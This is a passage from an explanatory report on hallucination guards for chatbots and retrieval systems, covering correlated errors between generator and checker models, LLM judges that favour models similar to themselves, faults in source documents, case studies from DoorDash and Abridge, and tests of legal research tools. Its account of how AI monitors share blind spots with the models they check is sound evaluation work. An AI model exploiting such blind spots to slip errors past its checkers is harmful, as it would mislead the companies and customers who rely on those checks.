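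A second guard also raises more false alarms. Suppose each guard flags 10% of correct claims, again with a correlation of 0.3 between their false alarms, and the company blocks any claim that either one flags. The false alarm rate rises from 10% to 16.3%. If 1% of claims are wrong, then in 10,000 claims the second guard catches 11 more errors and blocks about 620 more correct claims. It blocks about 56 correct claims for each extra error it catches, compared with 12 for the first guard.

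A company with a set of known hallucinations can measure the overlap directly by running both guards on the set and counting how many hallucinations both miss.

### Fifteen models, the same claims

Gorbett and Shaham of the bank Capital One and Jana of Columbia University tested 15 open-weight models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters, from five model families such as Llama and Qwen. The models judged claims from five public datasets, which include simple true or false statements, common misconceptions and film reviews. The researchers recorded two verdicts from each model on every claim. One was the probability the model gave to the word "Yes" when asked whether the claim was true, and the other came from a probe on its activations. They paired the models and counted the false claims that both models in a pair accepted.

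At first the text outputs did very badly, with both models accepting 30.2% of false claims, because the models said yes far too often. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers moved each output's threshold until it accepted as many claims as the probe did:

| | Text outputs | Probes |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if the mistakes were unrelated | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Added by correlation | 4.0% | 3.7% |
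| **False claims that both models accept** | **13.3%** | **9.1%** |

Nearly all of the improvement is in the first row. The probes shared fewer errors because each one made fewer errors, but their errors were about as correlated as those of the outputs (0.28 compared with 0.25). The comparison also gives the probes an advantage, because they were trained on labelled examples and the outputs were produced without any. The researchers turned off written reasoning in the six models that offer it, though a company using one of these models as a judge would probably leave it on.

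Some companies might have a reviewer read only the claims on which two guards disagree. In this study, disagreement exposed about 40% of the more accurate probe's errors, so the reviewer would not have seen the rest.

A common precaution is to use a guard from a different developer than the generator's. Gorbett and colleagues found that this helps very little. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36), but both models in a mixed pair still accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of probe, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. The mixed pairs were at a slight disadvantage in that result, because two families had only one model each. Those two models could appear only in mixed pairs, and they were less accurate than average. Without them,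 the second comparison was a tie.

Individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, partly because the datasets differed. A company will learn much more by testing the pair it plans to use than by checking who made each model.

### Testing with opposite claims

Counting shared errors normally requires people to label claims as true or false, but Gorbett and colleagues found a way to count some shared errors without labels. They give both models a claim and its opposite, such as "The airline accepts refund requests after travel" and "The airline does not accept refund requests after travel". Exactly one is true, so a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, even if nobody knows which. If both models accept both claims, they share an error.

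In the researchers' example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, each with one true claim and one false claim. Both models accept the false claim in 10 pairs. In six of those, both also accept the true claim, so the check finds the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, and without labels nobody can distinguish these errors from correct answers.

The check therefore gives a minimum for shared errors. Depending on the dataset, it found 30 to 78% of the errors that the adjusted text outputs shared and 5 to 77% of those the probes shared. A guard that has learned to answer opposite claims consistently will do well on this check no matter how often it is wrong.

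On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that both text outputs accepted were false. Half of all the claims in these pairs are false by design. Few generators make false claims that often, so the rates in a company would probably be lower.

A company could run the check on its own documents without paying for labels, but someone would have to confirm that the claims are opposites. For example, "Customers can request a refund before travel" and "Customers can request a refund after travel" might both be true.

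To find errors among the claims that both models accept, the researchers also ranked those claims by the lower of the two probes' confidence scores. Of the 10% with the lowest scores, 23% were false, compared with 10% of all accepted claims. An employee who has time to read only a few approved answers should therefore start with the lowest-scoring ones.

### When the generator writes the claims

In this study, both models judged claims that somebody else had written. A guard judges claims from the generator, which mostly writes statements that are plausible to it. The generator's hallucinations will therefore tend to be false claims that it would also accept if asked, rather than a random sample of false claims.

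Suppose the generator and the guard would each accept 20% of a general collection of false claims, with a correlation of 0.3. By the formula, they would both accept the same 8.8% of the claims. The guard would therefore accept 44% of the false claims that the generator accepts (8.8 out of 20). If the generator's hallucinations all came from the claims it accepts, a guard with an advertised catch rate of 80% would catch only 56% of those hallucinations.

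Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors are more correlated in this situation, but have not tested this. The effect could also be weaker than in the example, because a generator sometimes writes a statement that it would reject if asked to check it, particularly when its answer changes from one sample to the next. A guard with the source text also doesn't have to rely on what it learned in training.

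If a company measures how many of its own generator's mistakes the guard catches, it doesn't need to know when the two make the same mistake, because the catch rate already reflects any blind spots they share. A vendor's catch rate doesn't reflect those blind spots if it was measured on planted errors or on other models' mistakes.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. On the first, 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, while choosing at random among the three wrong options would give 33%. On the second, which had 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with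 13% for random choice.

Two models made more similar mistakes if they came from the same company, or if both were accurate, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two.

The researchers then used one model as a judge, treating its answers as correct when grading the other models. The judge overrated less accurate models, especially those from its own company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. A guard that checks answers from memory could have the same two problems. If a company upgrades its generator and keeps an older guard, the guard will wrongly flag some of the new model's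 improved answers.

Accurate models agree often simply because they are usually right, so a measure of similarity has to allow for that. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, which makes 82% in total. A standard measure compares the observed rate with this expected one:

similarity = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

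If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) refined this measure so that it treats two different wrong answers as disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option. They applied it to 130 models and found that models from different developers became more similar as they became more accurate. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

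Goel and colleagues also had nine models judge other models' written answers without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, but only 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B, although Llama scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% versus 41%). All nine judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

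Both studies used multiple-choice questions and models that are now old. Mistakes in the answer keys could also explain part of the trend. If the key is wrong, every strong model that gives the right answer appears to make the same error. As models make fewer real errors, these questions make up a larger share of the errors counted.

Even if models' errors become more correlated as the models improve, fewer hallucinations can still get past a pair of guards. Suppose two guards improve from each missing 20% of hallucinations to each missing 10%, while the correlation between their misses rises from 0.3 to 0.5. The share that gets past both falls from 8.8% to 5.5%. But the second guard catches 45% of what the first one misses, down from 56%, so it is less worth paying for.

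### A different kind of judge

If two language models make similar mistakes, a model that works differently might be a better guard. Decision models, which write no text, seem like good candidates. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. The models graded essays, dialogues and chatbot replies that people had already graded.

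The researchers took each decision model's 84 most confident errors on criteria with several grades and counted how often the LLM judges gave the same wrong grade. They compared this with how often it would happen if the errors were unrelated, allowing for each judge's general tendency to grade high or low.

| Decision model | LLM judges repeated the error | Expected if unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 96.0% | 50.3% |
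| Decider | 86.5% | 47.9% |

These numbers probably overstate the problem for a hallucination guard. Essay quality is partly a matter of opinion, and most of Jev's confident errors were on cases where the human graders disagreed with each other. A guard's task is closer to the yes-or-no questions in the study, such as whether a chatbot's reply about a health problem met a certain requirement. On those questions, the LLM judges repeated 44.4% of the Decider's confident errors, well below 86.5% but above the 24.8% expected. Rao and Callison-Burch found the same pattern for Jev on these questions as on the graded ones.

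They also simulated a two-stage system in which the decision model answers first and passes uncertain cases to an LLM judge. It often cut costs by more than half, but it was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge, even when they used the correct answers to choose the threshold. Combining the verdicts of several judges didn't reliably beat the best one either. Similarly, GauntletScore scored barely higher than its own general language model.

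Guards that often disagree don't necessarily work better together. In the cardiology study by Masimov and colleagues, two independent checkers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.505 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). But only about half of the claims that the system's checker rejected were real hallucinations, so many of the disagreements may have been over its false alarms. The researchers conclude that unreliable checking now limits improvement more than the generator does.

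### Adding a weak signal to a strong one

HALO checks figures and wording against the source without using a language model, so this check's mistakes should differ more from an LLM judge's. Răduță and colleagues tested the two together on RAGTruth by averaging the judge's risk score with the check's matching score, which had an AUROC of only 0.64 on its own.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | GPT-5.4-mini as judge |
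|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Judge averaged with matching | 0.841 | 0.837 |

Averaging the two signals made the ranking slightly worse with both judges. Răduță and colleagues report this even though it weakens the case for their product. They argue that a plain average is the wrong rule and suggest two others. A company could use labelled answers to learn how to weight each signal, or withhold an answer if either signal passes its own threshold.

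They tested neither rule, and the second would be hard to use. Judging by their figures, matching flags about 64% of good answers at the threshold they chose, so a system that withheld everything matching flagged would lose at least that share of good answers, however good the judge was. Matching would need a much stricter threshold for flagging, and would then catch fewer of the judge's misses. A learned weight is safer because it can shrink to almost zero if matching adds nothing.

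Combining the signals raised average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the answers ranked as riskiest, by 0.011 with each judge. The gain is small, but it suggests that matching adds some information.

The paper does not report the share of the judge's misses that matching catches, which would be the most useful number. Its evidence that the two judges "agree closely" is that their AUROCs are nearly equal, but two judges can have equal AUROCs and still be wrong about different answers. Matching may catch more of a judge's misses on invoice totals than on the prose in this test.

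### Faults in the source text

Two guards can also miss the same errors because they read the same documents. Suppose 10 of a chatbot's 100 wrong answers faithfully repeat a mistake in the company's documents. Every groundedness guard will pass these 10. Suppose also that two such guards each miss 10 of the other 90, and that these misses are unrelated. Each guard then misses 20 answers in total, and multiplying their miss rates would predict that 4 answers get past both. About 11 do, because both guards miss all 10 of the faithful answers and about one of the other 90. The correlation between their misses is 0.44, although the guards share only the documents. Adding a third guard of the same kind would still leave just over 10 errors undetected.

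For an airline, such errors could look like this:

| Fault | Example | What could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or outdated document | Last year's refund page is still online | Expiry dates, or a comparison with the current rules |
| Missing passage | The search finds a rule but not its exception | A separate search for exceptions |
| Evidence about something else | The answer gives a partner airline's baggage allowance | A check that the passage is about the right airline |

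Even by reading a page carefully, the guard can't tell that it is out of date if nothing on the page shows it. The airline has to keep its documents current or give the guard a second source, such as the database its staff use. The second source helps only if it is maintained separately, because a database filled in from the old page will contain the same mistake.

Missing passages are harder to notice, because the answer may match everything the search returned. Suppose the airline lets customers cancel for free within 24 hours of booking, except when the flight leaves within a week. If the search returns the rule without the exception, the chatbot will promise free cancellation to someone who flies tomorrow, and the guard will find full support for it.

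*LLM-FACETS* (2026), a framework for auditing language models, also scores how much of the retrieved text is relevant to the question and how much is noise. This score can reveal a search that returned the wrong page. It would not help with the cancellation rule, because the retrieved passage is entirely relevant and the score can't detect that the exception is missing. A guard could run its own search using the claims in the draft, but if it uses the same search engine, it may well miss the same exception.

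*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) compared three RAG systems and found that each gave a wrong answer in about 2% of cases even though its search had returned sources. The rate of errors that a guard would also miss may be lower, because in some of these cases the generator may have misread a good source, which a guard can catch. When the documents didn't contain the answer, the systems answered from memory anyway in 0 to 98% of cases, depending on how they were set up. A groundedness guard should be able to stop most of those answers.

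An answer can also mislead when the source supports every sentence in it. *Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (2025) gives the example of someone who asks whether antibiotics cause colon cancer. The system's reply opens with "yes" and says that antibiotics can slightly increase the risk. It doesn't mention that studies have found an association but there is no scientific evidence yet that antibiotics cause the cancer. A guard that checks whether each statement appears in the source could pass this reply.

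### Evidence about the wrong drug

*Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026), a paper from the medical AI company Lunit, studies what happens when a doctor asks about one drug and the system answers with evidence about another. Suppose a doctor asks how well drug X works against a certain cancer, and the search also returns a trial of drug Y in which 42% of patients responded. The system replies that 42% of patients responded and cites the trial. The number is right and the citation is real, but the doctor now believes that 42% of patients responded to drug X, which nobody has shown.

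The researchers tested 13 models on a benchmark that systematically varied the test conditions. Under the conditions most likely to cause the error, the models made it in 8 to 87% of cases. Models with extra medical training were no safer, and one of them made the error in 86.7% of cases. When the researchers removed the specific clinical evidence from the documents, the models stopped misattributing it and invented claims instead. That may be better for a company with a guard, because a groundedness check has a good chance of catching an invented claim.

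Those rates come from conditions designed to provoke the error. Caruzzo and colleagues also tested a deployed RAG system on 740 drug-disease combinations and found the error in 7.8%. The rate was 13.6% for recently approved drugs, perhaps because less has been written about them and the search adds material on similar drugs. This is only one system, but 7.8% is high for an error that standard checks for faithfulness, hallucinations and citations don't detect.

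The trial doesn't support the claim "42% of patients responded to drug X", so a guard that reads both carefully should flag it. AWS claims that its grounding check catches a similar error, in which a bank's chatbot gives the right percentage for the wrong fee. But the reply to the doctor may not name drug X, because the question already did. If the guard then checks "42% of patients responded" on its own, the trial supports it. The same happens if the retrieved passage refers only to "the drug" and the name is in a heading that the search left out.

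*Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) offers another explanation. Detectors that compare whole sentences or paragraphs can miss a single wrong name or date because the rest of the text still matches the evidence.

Caruzzo and colleagues recommend a check that tests only whether the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. Measured against human judgement, it found 98.7% of mismatches, and 97.0% of its flags were correct. They say that no existing framework includes such a check. It is simple enough for a company to add to its existing guard, and an airline could use the same idea to confirm that a baggage rule belongs to the right carrier.

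## Have guards reduced errors in real deployments?

The best evidence that a guard works would compare how often errors get through with and without it, on real customers' questions. Reviewers would judge the answers without knowing which ones the guard had handled. The company would also report how many good answers it lost because of the guard and how much longer customers waited. DoorDash, a delivery company, and Abridge, which sells software that drafts doctors' notes, have both described their guards in some detail, but their reported results fall well short of this standard.

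### DoorDash's support chatbot

*Path to high-quality LLM-based Dasher support automation* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how DoorDash built a chatbot that helps its delivery workers during deliveries. The chatbot is a RAG system that summarises the worker's problem, finds similar past cases, and gives the generator the help articles that resolved them. Some of its answers differed from the articles, often because the generator had learned outdated or incorrect information about DoorDash in training.

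The team first tried a more sophisticated guard, but it was too slow and expensive, so they replaced it with a two-stage one. The first stage compares the answer with passages from the help articles. If they aren't similar enough, an LLM judge checks whether the answer is grounded, fits the conversation and complies with company policy. When an answer fails, the system can try again or pass the worker to a human agent.

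Checking similarity first saves money, but a wrong answer that closely resembles an article never reaches the judge, even if one changed word reverses its meaning. The guard should be better at catching answers that differ greatly from the articles, which is the problem the team set out to solve.

Jia and colleagues report that the guard reduced hallucinations by 90% and potentially severe compliance problems by 99%. They don't say how often the chatbot hallucinated before, so the 90% could mean a fall from 20% of answers to 2%, or from 1% to 0.1%. They also don't say who or what identified the hallucinations. A human team at DoorDash reviews random transcripts, which would be a good way to identify them, but the company also uses an LLM judge to monitor quality.

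DoorDash also doesn't say how many answers the guard withheld, and withholding nine in ten at random would have produced the same 90% reduction. The guard was surely better than that, since the team mentions a "relatively small number of problematic responses" and says most of the work stays automated when people handle those. The team calls the delay "a notable drawback" but doesn't say how long it is. DoorDash has less reason to exaggerate than a company that sells guards, but it still has some, because its engineering blog helps it recruit.

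In January 2026, DoorDash reported another 90% reduction but didn't credit a guard. In *A simulation and evaluation flywheel to develop LLM chatbots at scale*, Warne, Gong and colleagues (2026) write that the support chatbot struggled with the amount of data it received, and sometimes misread a field or suggested a policy that didn't exist. They condensed the records from its tools into a short, structured summary. They tested the change in simulated conversations, with a language model playing the customer, and evaluated the results with an LLM judge that they had adjusted until it matched human verdicts closely enough.

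The 90% comes from these simulations. Warne and colleagues say it "carried over into production" but give no figures from live conversations. They also tried dozens of versions in the simulator, so the winning version may have scored higher partly because it suited those particular tests.

This second result makes the first harder to interpret. DoorDash was also improving its help articles, search and prompts when it introduced the guard in 2024, so a simple before-and-after comparison would attribute the effects of all those changes to the guard. The second result also suggests that a company should check its generator's input before paying for a guard, because clearer input can prevent an error without making the customer wait for a check.

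### Abridge's clinical notes

Abridge's software turns a conversation between a doctor and a patient into a draft note. *The Science of Confabulation Elimination*, an August 2025 company paper, describes a guard that corrects the draft before the doctor sees it. In the paper's example, a patient says they take Prozac, then corrects this to Lexapro, but the draft lists Prozac. A detector flags the claim and gives a reason. A second system then corrects the claim, deletes it, or dismisses the flag as a false alarm.

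Abridge also separates unsupported claims by how much harm they could do. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and a blood sugar test, it is reasonable to infer diabetes and mention it in the note, even if nobody said the word. But if the patient reported chest pain and the note records that they denied it, the error could affect treatment. A hospital that counted both as hallucinations would learn little about whether its notes were safe.

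Abridge tested its detector on more than 10,000 realistic encounters, in which it had altered some claims so that the conversation no longer supported them. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, and GPT-4o caught 82%, so GPT-4o missed six times as many (18% compared with 3%). Abridge described this as being "6x more likely to find and fix hallucinations", but by its own figures the detector is only about 1.2 times as likely to find one, and the result doesn't measure fixing.

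The 97% is also hard to judge without a false alarm rate. Altered claims may be easier to spot than natural errors, as deliberately wrong answers were in the Amazon researchers' tests. Abridge gives no error rates for real notes with and without the guard.

Doctors review every note before it enters the patient's record, and they can click on a statement to see the evidence for it. A trial would therefore have to count errors in both the drafts and the notes that doctors sign. If doctors read cleaner drafts less carefully, the signed notes will improve less than the drafts do.

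### Legal research tools

Independent researchers have tested AI products for lawyers more thoroughly, but as whole products rather than testing the guards inside them. LexisNexis had advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, had said that it avoided hallucinations through trusted content and "checks and balances". In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) put 202 legal questions to three of these companies' products and to GPT-4 between March and May 2024. They publicly registered the questions in advance so that they could not pick ones that made the products look bad.

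The researchers graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or cited a source that did not support it. They counted refusals and correct statements without a citation as incomplete.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 19% | 62% | Over 1 in 6 |

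GPT-4 hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). Lexis+ AI, Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI all hallucinated less often, but Ask Practical Law AI did so largely by not answering. About half of its complete answers contained a hallucination, compared with 44% of Westlaw's and about 21% of Lexis+ AI's. Magesh and colleagues found that direct answers from Westlaw and Ask Practical Law AI, both Thomson Reuters products, were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

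The comparison with GPT-4 can't isolate the effect of a guard, because GPT-4 also had no legal database and its instructions included "Do not hedge unless absolutely necessary", which probably made it hallucinate more. Only the vendor could measure that effect, by testing the product with its checks switched off.

Some of the errors show how a narrow check can fail. In one example, quoted in LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026), the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed. The tool cited a real case that another judge had decided. The citation leads to a real document, so a guard that checks only whether the case exists would pass it. LexisNexis later clarified that it promised hallucination-free linked citations, not perfection.

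Westlaw's tool sometimes relied on an overruled case without citing it. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the tool wrote its statements first and added citations afterwards, leaving out any case that Westlaw's system marked as bad law. If so, this filtering removed the citation that could have revealed the error but left the false statement in place. The researchers call this dangerous because "it impedes verification of the claims most likely to be false".

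### The vendors' replies and later tests

The first version of the study covered Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI but not its Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for researching cases and statutes (LawNext, *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate*, 2024). The company then gave the researchers access to Westlaw's tool, which hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI (LawNext, *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates*, 2024). LexisNexis had meanwhile publicised its lead over Thomson Reuters in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*.

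Mike Dahn, head of Westlaw product management at Thomson Reuters, replied that the company's own tests showed about 90% accuracy, and that the study included types of questions its customers rarely or never ask. Some questions were unusual, such as one asking for a case showing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels. But only 22 of the 202 questions contained a false premise like this, and the products were most accurate on those. They also hallucinated on ordinary research questions, including some from bar exam courses. Two lawyers graded each answer in Thomson Reuters' tests, which is a sound method, but outsiders can't check the result without the questions and answers.

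The vendors have updated their products since 2024, so the error rates above may no longer apply. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested newer tools from both companies on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment law. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis+ AI answered 64% correctly, while answering "yes" every time would have scored 50%. Lexis+ AI also changed 12 of 24 answers when asked about three states at a time instead of all fifty.

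Afane and colleagues' university developed a rival tool, STARA, which scored 83%. The researchers then found 135 cases in which STARA was right and the official answer key was wrong. They raised STARA's score to 92% but didn't rescore the other tools. The corrections could raise Westlaw's score by at most eight points, so STARA would still be well ahead. The Westlaw tool also accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut background that they gave the other tools. The test measures accuracy, so a wrong "no" counts as an error even if the tool invented nothing.

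Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reported a more favourable result. Lawyers and law librarians graded answers to 200 research questions without knowing who or what had written them. Three specialised legal products cited better sources than ChatGPT but were about as accurate overall, at 78 to 81% against ChatGPT's 80%. The three did not include Westlaw or LexisNexis. Vendors could withdraw before publication, which tends to remove poor results, and at least one participant was a customer of Vals AI.

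*How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) tested eight research systems, each combining a search method with a generator. Between 8 and 48% of their answers contained a contradicted or unsupported claim. For some systems, though, the paper reports more answers with a contradiction than answers with any hallucination, which cannot be right if both counts use the same evidence. The rate for systems using GPT-5 ranged from 8 to 36%, depending on the search method and the body of law, so a guard would still have many errors to catch.

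*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a guard that looks up legal citations and checks them against the cited cases. It caught 84.4% of the planted errors, but its F1 was only 55.0%, which implies that about 41% of its flags were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the test were wrong. In a brief with fewer errors, an even larger share of the flags a lawyer had to check would probably be false alarms.

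### What people do with the answers

Dahn argues that lawyers can usually identify a wrong answer quickly by following its references, but this only helps if they check. LLRX describes *U.S. v. Farris*, in which a federal appeals court found false quotations in a brief that a lawyer's staff had prepared with Westlaw's CoCounsel. The cases cited were real, but the lawyer had not checked what the tool said about them. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) reports that in October 2026 another court reviewed filings by someone who admitted taking legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

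The same paper cites a public tracker that lists 2,203 court matters involving AI hallucinations, 1,264 of them from 2026. The tracker covers every kind of AI tool and includes only the mistakes that somebody noticed. Nobody can calculate an error rate from it without knowing how many filings relied on AI, but it shows that the risk of public embarrassment has not made everyone check AI output.

Public defenders interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said misleading summaries were harder to detect than obviously wrong citations. One had asked a legal AI tool whether Missouri recognises temporary insanity as a defence. The answer sounded reasonable and cited a case, but the case did not support it. A reader has to open the case to find such an error, which takes away much of the time the tool saves.

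Since its launch, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research has displayed a notice that it can produce inaccuracies. The notice is the same for every answer, so it doesn't help lawyers decide which answers to check more carefully. A guard's warning is more useful because it identifies a specific claim, but readers may then assume that claims without a warning are correct.

If employees stop checking the answers a guard doesn't flag, whether the guard still helps depends on how many errors it catches. Suppose employees receive 100 wrong answers and would notice 30 of them without a guard. A guard flags 78, matching HalluGuard's catch rate on RAGTruth, and employees act on every flag. If they keep checking unflagged answers as before, they catch about 85 errors in total. If they stop, they catch 78. But with a guard that flags only 27, as HHEM did on the relabelled RAGTruth++, employees who stop checking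 unflagged answers would catch three fewer errors than they would with no guard.

False alarms could also make a good guard less effective. If most flags are wrong and employees start dismissing half of them without looking, a guard that flags 78 errors would stop only 39. A vendor's catch rate doesn't account for this because it measures the guard without the people who use it.

### A trial that a company could run

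An airline could find out what its guard achieves by running it on every answer but letting it act for only half of its customers. For the other half, the guard would record its verdicts and the chatbot would deliver its answers as usual. The airline should assign customers to the two groups at random. Each customer should stay in the same group, because someone who saw a warning on one answer might read the next one differently.

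Reviewers would then label a random sample of drafts from both groups, including those the guard withheld, without seeing its verdicts. They would need the retrieved passages and the airline's current rules and booking records to catch answers that match the passages but are false. Like Abridge, they should record how serious each error is. If the guard corrects answers, they should also grade the original and corrected versions in random order, without knowing which is which.

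Because the guard scores every draft, the labels can be used to calculate its catch rate and false alarm rate. Comparing the groups shows how the guard affects customers, including how long they wait, how often they ask for an employee and how many wrong answers they receive. Comparing them in the same weeks also avoids DoorDash's difficulty, because any improvement to the search or the documents affects both groups.

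The number of labels depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. This table uses the error rates calculated earlier for HalluGuard, and assumes that the airline samples one delivered answer per customer and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level:

| Error rate without guard | Error rate with guard | Answers to label in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | 2.0% | About 220 |
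| 1% | 0.25% | About 1,700 |

An airline that answers thousands of questions a day could collect even the larger sample. It would need a still larger one to measure the effect on serious errors alone, because they are rarer.

A third group of customers could receive flagged answers with a warning instead of having them withheld. The airline could record how often these customers check an answer by opening the policy page or contacting an employee. It could then compare how often this group and the group without a guard check wrong answers that the guard failed to flag. If the warning group checks them less often, its customers are taking the lack of a warning as a sign that an answer is correct.

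Few customers would receive such answers, so an experiment with employees would be quicker. Each employee would review the same answers, including some of the chatbot's past mistakes, but different groups would see different numbers of false alarms. If the group with the most false alarms also overlooks the most flagged errors, the airline should raise the guard's threshold, even though the guard will then flag fewer errors.

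The airline should not knowingly let customers act on a seriously wrong answer for the sake of a trial. For refund questions, it could record the guard's verdicts in the background while an employee approves every reply before it goes out. This would still measure how many errors the guard catches and how many good answers it would block, but not how customers respond.

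## Is unreliability what holds companies back, and do guards change that?

Suppose the airline runs its trial and finds that the guard removes three quarters of the chatbot's wrong answers. Its customers are better off at once, but the airline may or may not give the chatbot more work as a result. The argument that guards lead companies to use more AI has four steps:

1. Companies hold back from AI because it makes mistakes.
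2. Hallucinations are a large share of those mistakes.
3. Guards remove enough of the hallucinations at a cost companies accept.
4. Companies then let AI do more.

A guard can be worth its price even if this argument fails, because fewer wrong answers are valuable in themselves. But a company that buys one to expand its use of AI needs all four steps of the argument to be true.

### How widely companies use AI

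Between December 2025 and early May 2026, 17 to 20% of US businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Fortune reported in December 2026 that the share had reached a quarter. Older figures are hard to compare with these because the Census Bureau changed its question in November 2025. It used to ask whether a business used AI to produce goods or services, and now asks whether it uses AI in any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026).

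Other surveys find far more use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. One reason for the gap is that the Census figure counts all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed the Census data and found that 18% of firms used AI around the start of 2026, or 32% when weighted by number of employees. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, the share was 50 to 60%. Only about 10% of the businesses in the Census sample responded, so the results could be biased even with 117,000 responses.

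Most of this use is narrow. In the same data, 57% of firms using AI use it in three or fewer business functions, and 66% use it only to help employees with their tasks. The most common task for generative AI is writing or editing, where the employee who asked for the text usually reads it first. Only about 10% of AI-using businesses had handed an employee's task over to AI, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A guard matters most to a company deciding whether to let AI work without someone reading everything it writes, and few companies have reached that point.

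### What companies say stops them

Businesses that stay away from AI rarely blame its mistakes. In North Carolina, whose results closely match the national ones, the most common reason for having no plans to use AI is that it is "not applicable" to the business, followed by not knowing what AI can do. Euro-area firms that use little or no AI most often mention a lack of skills, followed by data privacy, ethics and compatibility with existing systems, according to Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026). Some of these answers may reflect disappointment with AI's reliability, since a shop owner who once got nonsense from a chatbot might well tick "not applicable". But adding a guard won't persuade an owner who sees no use for AI.

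People who build AI agents give a different answer. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Measuring Agents in Production* that reliability is the main bottleneck. They surveyed developers of 86 agents in production or pilots and interviewed 20 teams. When asked for their top priority in development, 38% of the developers chose technical performance, 17% compliance and 3% governance. The 38% somewhat overstates how many put reliability first, because "technical performance" also covers whether a system can handle more users.

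In the interviews, seven of the 20 teams lacked adequate tests and relied on experts to review the output while they built some. Five had trouble with correctness as tasks became more complex. Five teams had trouble connecting the agent to older systems with their own security and compliance rules, which limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. A guard would help with correctness and might reduce the expert review, but it wouldn't help connect the agent to older systems.

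A developer's top priority may not be what stops projects. The developers in this study had all got their agents to at least the pilot stage, so their answers can't explain why other projects failed. A survey of why projects were abandoned would be better evidence. Until one exists, a company can review its own shelved projects and count how many it dropped because of wrong output, and how many because of messy data or lack of demand.

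### Wider use, but no more profit

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on the consulting firm McKinsey's annual survey of companies on AI, which 1,719 people answered in May and June 2026. One in five respondents whose organisations use AI said that operating costs had limited that use. They were describing something that had already happened, so their answers are closer to evidence of an actual obstacle than a general worry would be. Even so, 60% expected their organisations to spend more on AI in the coming year.

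Only 37% of respondents said that AI had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit, compared with 39% the year before in Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025). Over the same period, the share who said their organisation was scaling up AI rose from 38 to 44%, and the share of large companies scaling up AI agents rose from 27 to 40%. Models also improved considerably during that year. If mistakes were the main obstacle to profiting from AI, the share reporting a contribution to profit should probably have risen.

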